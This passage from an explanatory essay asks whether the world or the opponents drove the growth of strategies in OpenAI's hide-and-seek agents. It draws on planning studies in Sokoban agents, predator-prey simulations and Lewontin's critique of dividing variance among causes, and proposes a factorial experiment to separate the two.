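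Two studies by another group also found evidence of planning. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a plan inside the network that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead and also affects them. Training had encouraged the network to sometimes walk in circles at the start of a puzzle, which gave it time to calculate. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, identified parts of the mechanism. Certain numbers in the network's memory stand for "a box on this square will go right", and the connections between them extend a route by one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along the route and erase its last few steps, so that another route can replace it.

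### What a similar test of the hiders would need

No published study appears to have examined OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents in this way, so whether they plan remains open. The Sokoban results show that model-free training can produce planning, which removes one reason for ruling it out but does not make it likely in a different network and game. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a second type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they write that it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

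*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes a checklist of findings that would indicate planning in a Sokoban agent. Several items would carry over to hide-and-seek: internal information about consequences many steps ahead, probes that clearly beat a suitable baseline, and plans that change when a route is blocked. Others depend on the design of the Sokoban network, whose memory has a separate place for each square, so a probe can look at one square at a time. The hide-and-seek network averages its information about all the objects and passes the result into a memory of 256 numbers, where a plan for one box would be harder to find.

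Researchers could first save those 256 numbers early in the preparation phase, before the hider has touched anything, and train a probe to predict which box will end up in which doorway. They would need a good control, because the nearest box is easy to guess from the layout alone. They could then add the direction that represents a different box and see whether the hider fetches that one. They could also hold the hiders still for ten steps and lengthen the preparation phase by ten, to see whether time to calculate leads to better shelters. Locking the chosen box halfway through would also be useful, but a hider that switched to another box might only be following a learned response to stuck boxes.

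Studies of other hiding games do not settle whether agents learn to plan. *Visual Hide and Seek* analysed what its agents' networks had learned to represent, including whether a hider can tell that it is visible, but a hider can know this without planning. In *Learning Generalizable Visual Representations via Interactive Gameplay* (2019), an agent that has hidden an object simulates a seeker in a "mental environment" and predicts which of the seeker's actions would succeed. The designers built this simulation into the agent, and the simulated seeker repeats the path that the real one took. This shows that a hider can contain a model of its opponent, but not that competition alone would produce one.

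### When planning beats habit

Whether agents learn to plan may also depend on whether planning would help them. Mugan and MacIver measured this in their simulations of a prey animal fleeing a predator on a 15-by-15 grid, where safety is at least 14 moves away. The predator is about one and a half times as fast as the prey. It heads for the prey 75 per cent of the time and otherwise moves at random.

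A prey that plans can imagine up to 5,000 situations before every step. With four possible moves each time, looking six moves ahead takes 4⁶ = 4,096 situations, so it can't look ahead all the way to safety. A prey that acts from habit follows an old route to the end, whatever the predator does. Mugan and MacIver took these routes from the planner's successes so that both kinds of prey would start with the same knowledge.

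The researchers varied the number of obstacles and measured clutter by its entropy. If a fraction p of the squares is blocked, this is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The conversion to blocked squares below follows from the formula, if obstacles cover less than half of the grid.

| Clutter | Entropy | Squares blocked | Did planning beat habit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.0 to 0.3 | up to about 5% | No significant difference |
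| Medium | 0.4 to 0.6 | about 8 to 15% | Yes |
| High | 0.7 to 0.9 | about 19 to 32% | No significant difference |

On an open grid, the prey's best route nearly always followed the edge, and a crowded grid left only one or two routes, so the prey could reuse old routes on both. On a grid with medium clutter, the prey could hide or lure the predator away, and the right move depended on where the predator was.

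The size of the advantage is less clear than its existence. Northwestern Engineering's *Hunting in Savanna-like Landscapes May Have Poured Jet Fuel on Brain Evolution* (2020) calls it a "huge survival payoff" but gives no figure. Mugan and MacIver plot both survival rates and report that the difference at medium clutter is highly significant (p < 0.0001), which is evidence that the difference isn't due to chance but doesn't measure its size. An earlier account of the simulations, *Arbitrating between planning and habit in naturalistic environments* (Mugan and MacIver, 2019), plots the survival rates on a scale from 10 to 50 per cent, so the gap can hardly exceed 40 percentage points.

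Constant planning was not necessary either. In the earlier account, a prey that planned only when moving from sheltered areas into open ones relied on habit 75 to 85 per cent of the time. Its survival rate was 9 per cent lower than a full-time planner's, a difference that was not statistically significant. Good eyesight mattered too. When the researchers limited the prey's vision to between one and five squares in environments with medium clutter, planning did no better than habit did with full vision.

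The simulations favour planning in some respects. The prey has a perfect map and an accurate model of the predator, which doesn't plan at all. In their supplementary notes, Mugan and MacIver say that this planning method is not biologically feasible, although they expect more realistic methods to give similar results. The version of habit they tested is also very rigid. A hide-and-seek agent chooses a new action at every step based on what it observes, so even without planning it could react to a seeker coming round a corner. Their results show that planning beats blind repetition when there is moderate cover, but not that it beats a well-trained set of responses.

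Mugan and MacIver's argument also gives little reason to expect planning in fort building. They say that planning helps when the situation keeps changing, and that habit can replace it when threats and opportunities stay in place. During the preparation phase, the seekers stand still and nothing moves unless a hider moves it. Planning would be more useful once the seekers can move, when a hider without a finished shelter has to keep walls between itself and a pursuer.

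## Can the growth in complexity be divided between world and opponents?

The transfer tests gave little sign that the agents became more capable in general, so the growth in hide-and-seek was mainly in the number of strategies. The question of whether the world or the opponents "drove" that growth could mean which was necessary for it, which set its order and pace, which limited it, or which determined what the agents did. The experiment supports a different answer to each of these questions.

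### Four meanings of "drives"

The world and the opponents were both necessary. Removing the seekers would eliminate all six phases, and removing the walls, boxes and ramps would eliminate five, leaving only running and chasing. These losses add up to eleven, although there are only six phases, because five of the phases need both. Necessity therefore can't be divided into shares that add up to 100 per cent. The rules also don't require an opponent that adapts, since Chen and colleagues' seeker learned to use a ramp to reach a hider that never moved.

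The opponents explain much of the order in which strategies appear, since ramps are of little use until somebody builds a fort. But how quickly they appear depends heavily on the world. In one of their food games, Baker and colleagues put three hiders, two seekers and eight long boxes in an open area where food kept reappearing at new places in a central square. When the square's sides were a sixth as long as those of the play area, the hiders learned to fence in the whole square after about 15 billion samples of play. When the sides were a fifth as long, the fence had to be 20 per cent longer, and learning to build it took about 45 billion samples. With sides a quarter as long, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. The number of opponents and the way they learned were the same each time.

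The ceiling on complexity is harder to attribute to either the world or the opponents. In Leibo and colleagues' Go example, the second player seems to raise the ceiling, since the board stays the same. Yet the hide-and-seek agents also had opponents, and their game probably stops at six phases. The two cases are consistent if the world limits how far an opponent can raise the ceiling. On a three-by-three Go board, for example, a second player would add little, because the first can take control by starting in the centre. Baker and colleagues' hope for open-ended growth is similarly limited to "sufficiently complex environments".

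Even a large world doesn't guarantee growth. Learners can cycle endlessly, as in rock-paper-scissors, and Leibo and colleagues warn that they can also forget. A new policy may lose to one it replaced long ago, and an old strategy can return. If hiders stopped guarding ramps because seekers had stopped using them, using ramps would work again, and an observer might count its return as progress. Training against many older opponents reduces this risk. Some forgetting is harmless, though. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard sequences from human Go and later dropped some of them in favour of new variations.

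What the agents did, the content of their behaviour, came largely from the objects and rules. In the game where hiders protected food, they learned to push the seekers into a corner and box them in. Baker and colleagues varied a penalty for hiders that went too close to the walls:

| When the penalty applied | What the hiders did | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | One hider stayed inside the trap with the seekers | 35 billion |
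| After the preparation phase | All the hiders got out of the trap | 70 billion |
| Throughout the game | They stayed near the centre and pushed the seekers with a long box | 140 billion |

The hiders had the same reason to trap the seekers in all three versions, but only the strictest penalty led them to use a box as a pushing tool. Opponents can also shape which behaviours are learned, especially where there are few objects. In Bansal and colleagues' contests, a wrestler stepped aside at the edge of the ring in response to its opponent's charge rather than to anything in its surroundings.

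### Why shares of variation are not shares of causes

Using statistics to calculate how much of the growth is due to each factor would be a mistake of a kind that the geneticist Richard Lewontin explained in a dispute about genes, environment and IQ. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; first published in 1974) compares two pairs of workers. If two men lay bricks, we can measure their contributions to the wall by counting each man's bricks. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't work out who built more of the wall by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks.

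Researchers commonly avoid this problem by dividing up the differences between cases instead of the result itself. Lewontin's formula for genes and environments can be rewritten for walls and team sizes:

Y − m = (W − m) + (T − m) + I + e.

Here Y is the number of phases in one setting and m is the average over all settings. W is the average for settings with the same walls, and T is the average for settings with the same team sizes. I is the interaction, the part of the result left over after adding the two separate effects, and e is chance. Lewontin objects that the averages depend on which cases happen to be in the sample, so the calculation describes that sample and not how the causes work.

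Four results from Baker and colleagues' comparison of randomized settings show the problem:

| Number of phases | Teams of 1 to 3 | One against one | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With walls** | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Without walls** | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| **Average** | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |

Walls add 3 phases on average, but this average matches neither team size, since they add 4 phases for single agents and 2 for larger teams. Larger teams add 1 phase on average, with 2 added where there are no walls and none where there are.

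The credit also depends on which factor we add first. The poorest setting has 2 phases and the richest has 6, so there are 4 to explain. If we add walls first, they account for all 4 and larger teams for none. If we add larger teams first, each factor accounts for 2. Averaging the two orders gives walls 3 and larger teams 1, which adds up to 4. Game theorists call this division the Shapley value. It is a reasonable way to share a prize between partners, but it is still a convention for dividing credit, since adding walls did not produce 3 more phases at either team size.

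Another weakness of shares of variation is that they change with the mix of settings. When the four settings are equally common, the squared differences from the average add up to 11. Walls account for 9 of these, team size for 1 and the interaction for 1. The table below repeats the calculation for other mixes, with each team size always used in half the settings.

| Settings that have walls | Share for walls | Share for team size | Share for interaction |
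|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| One in ten | 47% | 47% | 5% |
| None | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The agents' behaviour in each setting is the same in every row, so walls look nine times as important as team size in the first row and equally important in the second only because the sample has changed. *Diversity and its causes*, a later discussion of Lewontin's work, asks whether the proper mix is an even one, one chosen to suit the researcher, or the one that history has produced. For animals, the historical mix at least describes a real population, but games of hide-and-seek have no natural population to sample fairly.

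Removing one source of variation can even increase the total variation, which would be impossible if each factor contributed its own share. In the even mix, the average squared difference is 2.75. If we fix team size by using only one-against-one games, the counts are 6 and 2, and the average rises to 4.

Lewontin allows one exception, which would apply here if walls added the same number of phases for every team size, because their effect would then be the same in any sample. Otherwise he recommends studying the norm of reaction, a full list of the outcomes that different combinations produce. In his example, fruit-fly larvae of many genetic types were raised at three temperatures, and types that survived well at one temperature often did worse than others at another. For hide-and-seek, the four separate counts form such a list, and they contain more information than the averages of 3 and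 1.

These four counts can't show what learning opponents contribute, because every setting includes them. Both settings with walls reached the game's probable limit of six phases, so larger teams may have helped there without raising the count. The lone hiders on the open floor also reached their second phase with a movable shield rather than a fort.

Counting phases also treats them as equal units, though some took far more games to reach than others. The standard agents needed 25 million games to reach a count of two phases, 110 million for four and 458 million for six. If we use these numbers of games instead of the phase counts, the share for walls in the even mix rises from 82 to about 98 per cent. Neither scale is clearly the right one, and the choice between them changes the answer even though the agents' behaviour is the same.

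### When competitors also change the world

Adding competitors usually changes the surroundings too, so comparing agents with and without opponents does not reliably separate the effects of the world from those of the opponents. Leibo and colleagues mention an extreme case from the history of life. Early photosynthesizing organisms were the main source of the oxygen in the atmosphere, on which many later organisms depended.

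The same problem appears on a small scale in Williams's (2006) dissertation, *Signal Use and Emergent Cooperation*, which simulates tribes that build towers. Williams gave each tribe a tower and scattered numbered bricks around the world. A tribe scored by stacking bricks 1 to 5 in order, and the bricks were then scattered again. Its members, which Williams calls animats, could search, fetch, carry, attack, defend and signal to one another. They learned from rewards, and when one died, an untrained newcomer replaced it.

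All members started with the same abilities, but some came to specialize. In one tribe, five members each concentrated on a different brick, while a sixth mostly explored and defended. Williams measured such specialization with a "differentiation factor", based on how much the members of a tribe differed in their choices. He ran tribes both alone and against a rival, with different rules about who could give orders to whom:

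| Who could give orders | Actions: alone | Actions: with a rival | Signals: alone | Signals: with a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older members | 10.95 | 39.31 | 2.67 | 11.55 |
| Higher-scoring members | 12.02 | 36.10 | 2.74 | 10.80 |
| Everybody | 12.28 | 39.25 | 3.33 | 11.01 |
| Nobody | 12.62 | 32.62 | 1.75 | 5.69 |

Williams summarizes the difference as "nearly four times", though the ratios in his figures range from about 2.6 to 4.3. The increase is large and appears under every rule, so competition was associated with more specialization.

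But the rival tribe added complexity as well as competition. Bricks were scarcer because its members carried them around and its unfinished tower could hold up to four more. Attack and defence became useful, which gave each animat more worthwhile actions. Enemies and their tower also activated senses that a lone tribe never used. Williams could not tell whether specialization increased because of the competition itself or because of this added complexity. He suggests that a lone tribe in an equally complex world would make a fair comparison, but he could not build such a world because he had no way to measure complexity.

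Some of these effects could be imitated without a rival. An experimenter could remove bricks as fast as a second tribe would have used them, or put up a dummy tower that holds four. If scarcity alone raised the differentiation factor from about 11 to 30, most of the apparent effect of competition would be due to scarcity. Attacks would be harder to imitate, because an attacker that chooses when to attack is already an opponent of some kind.

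The differentiation factor is also a doubtful measure of complexity. In a smaller experiment, two competing tribes could stack the bricks in any order, which made the task easier. The factor for actions rose from 38 to 52, while the factor for signals fell from 12 to 7. More specialized tribes no longer scored clearly better, although this result is uncertain because there were only fifteen trials. Members' actions differed more on the easier task even though the competition was the same, so a higher factor does not necessarily mean a harder problem.

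### A design that would separate the causes

To separate the effects of world and opponents, an experiment has to vary both and include every combination. The closest existing study, *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2021), varied each separately in four grid games. In some runs, copies of a single policy trained together on between 1 and 10,000 layouts. In others, populations of up to 8 different policies, or 16 in Capture the Flag, trained on a single layout. Training on more layouts helped agents cope with unfamiliar ones in all four games. Larger populations produced stronger agents in two, Capture the Flag and a cooking game called Overcooked.

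Without runs that combine many layouts with many policies, nobody can tell whether each kind of variety makes the other more or less useful. In Capture the Flag, the agents' Elo rating on unfamiliar layouts rose from 258 to 1,369 with more layouts and, in the other set of runs, from 751 to 1,145 with more policies. The ratings come from two different pools of players, so the gains of 1,111 and 394 points can't be compared. All the other players also kept learning during training, so the study varied how many kinds of opponent there were but not whether they adapted.

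For hide-and-seek, an experimenter could use a sparse world, with a few boxes on an open floor, and a rich one, with rooms, long boxes and ramps. In each world, hiders would train under four conditions:

| Opponent | What the hiders face |
|---|---|
| Absent | Moving cameras that cost them points when they are in view |
| Fixed | One saved seeker policy that reacts during a game but no longer learns |
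| Replayed | Seeker policies saved during another training run, in their original order |
| Adapting | Seekers that learn from playing against these hiders |

The cameras give the hiders a reason to hide even when there are no seekers. Fixed seekers add an opponent that reacts to what a hider does. Replayed seekers also improve during training, but on a schedule taken from another run, whereas adapting seekers respond to these hiders' weaknesses. Comparing replayed and adapting seekers therefore tests whether the opponents have to learn from these hiders or only have to improve over time.

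Parts of this design already exist in other fields. In *Search Self-play* (2025), one language-model agent sets search tasks and another solves them. When the task-setter stopped learning, the solver's training reward levelled off near 0.9, and its scores on two separate question sets rose and then fell. Letting both agents learn gave the best average score. In biology, *Understanding Bacteriophage Specificity in Natural Microbial Communities* describes experiments on viruses that infect bacteria. Researchers can freeze both at any point and revive them later, much as one saves and reloads policies. One virus was more likely to evolve to infect additional types of bacteria when the bacteria evolved alongside it than when researchers held them constant. Researchers can also vary resources and population density, so they could combine different surroundings with different opponents.

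In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (2014), Zaman, Meyer and colleagues evolved computer programs together as hosts and parasites. Their results are good evidence that adapting opponents can drive the evolution of complex traits. The combined design would test whether such opponents have the same effect in a poorer or richer world.

The two worlds and four opponents give eight conditions. The experimenter would have to match their difficulty, or a difference in results might only mean that one condition was too hard for beginners. To do this, the experimenter could adjust the preparation time, or the cameras' speed in the camera version, so that hiders in every condition stay hidden for about half of the scored steps. Each hider policy should also get the same amount of experience, since ordinary self-play with shared parameters lets hiders learn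 from the seekers' practice too.

Success in the game would be a poor basis for comparison because each group of hiders would have played a different game. The experimenter should test all of them on the same new tasks, such as closing unfamiliar rooms or reaching a platform with unfamiliar objects. *SPIRAL* (2025) took this approach with language models, training them on competitive games and then testing them on eight sets of reasoning problems, where they improved by up to 10.5 per cent. The agents should also take the tests before training. *GameSmith* (2026) compared two methods of self-play training for language models and found that the models from one played better, but those models had already been better before any self-play. In hide-and-seek, an experimenter could easily mistake an earlier advantage for an effect of training if some runs began with agents that could already chase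 or handle boxes.

Suppose that the outside tests gave these invented success rates:

| | Absent | Fixed | Replayed | Adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sparse world** | 10% | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| **Rich world** | 15% | 30% | 50% | 60% |

In the sparse world, seekers that adapted to these hiders would have the same effect as seekers that followed another run's timetable. In the rich world, adapting seekers would add 10 percentage points. Going from no opponent to an adapting one would add 10 points in the sparse world and 45 in the rich one. The difference of 35 points would be the interaction, and nobody could assign it to either factor alone. If instead each step from left to right added the same amount in both worlds, a division between world and opponents would at least make sense for the worlds tested.

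### Objections to the design

A seeker cannot be exactly the same opponent in both worlds, because one trained in the rich world may have learned to climb ramps, which is useless where there are none. If the experimenter takes the seekers for each world from earlier runs in that world, those in the rich world will probably be more skilled, and part of the world's effect will be mistaken for an effect of the opponents. Using the same seekers in both worlds avoids this, but places some of them in unfamiliar surroundings. Running the experiment both ways would show how much the choice matters, though it would not make the two factors fully independent.

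Biologists have found a similar dependence between opponents. *Host coevolution alters the adaptive landscape of a virus* compared six evolved viruses with their ancestor on two kinds of bacteria, the original kind and one that had evolved alongside the viruses. Four of the evolved viruses had a larger advantage over their ancestor on the evolved bacteria, one had a larger advantage on the original bacteria, and one did about equally well on both. Results with one saved seeker may be just as specific to that seeker, so the fixed condition would need several seekers from different phases and runs.

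Matching difficulty can also remove part of the effect the experiment is meant to measure. An adapting opponent may help because it keeps the game neither too easy nor too hard. If the experimenter adjusts the preparation time to do the same for fixed seekers, the two conditions may give similar results because the adjustment controls difficulty in place of the adapting opponent. Comparing runs with and without the adjustment would help show how much of an adapting opponent's benefit comes from keeping the difficulty suitable.

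The absent condition is the least reliable of the four. Hiders can learn the timing of a camera that moves along a fixed path, and a camera that moves at random can't follow a hider that runs. If hiders built shelters against cameras, that would be good evidence that they don't need an opponent to learn to build. If they didn't, the reason might be the lack of an opponent, or that dodging cameras is easier than moving boxes.

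Two worlds are also a small sample of possible worlds, and "richness" can vary in more than one way. Rooms make it easier to close a shelter, while ramps make it easier to break into one, so adding both at once could hide their opposite effects. Testing them separately would double the number of worlds and the amount of training.

Ten runs in each of the eight conditions would already take a lot of computing time. OpenAI's agents needed 34 hours to reach ramp defence, so 80 such runs, one after another on the same equipment, would take about 113 days. Continuing them all to surf defence would take more than a year. The small quadrant world would need much less computing time, but its sequence ends at ramp defence, so an experiment there could not test what led to surfing.
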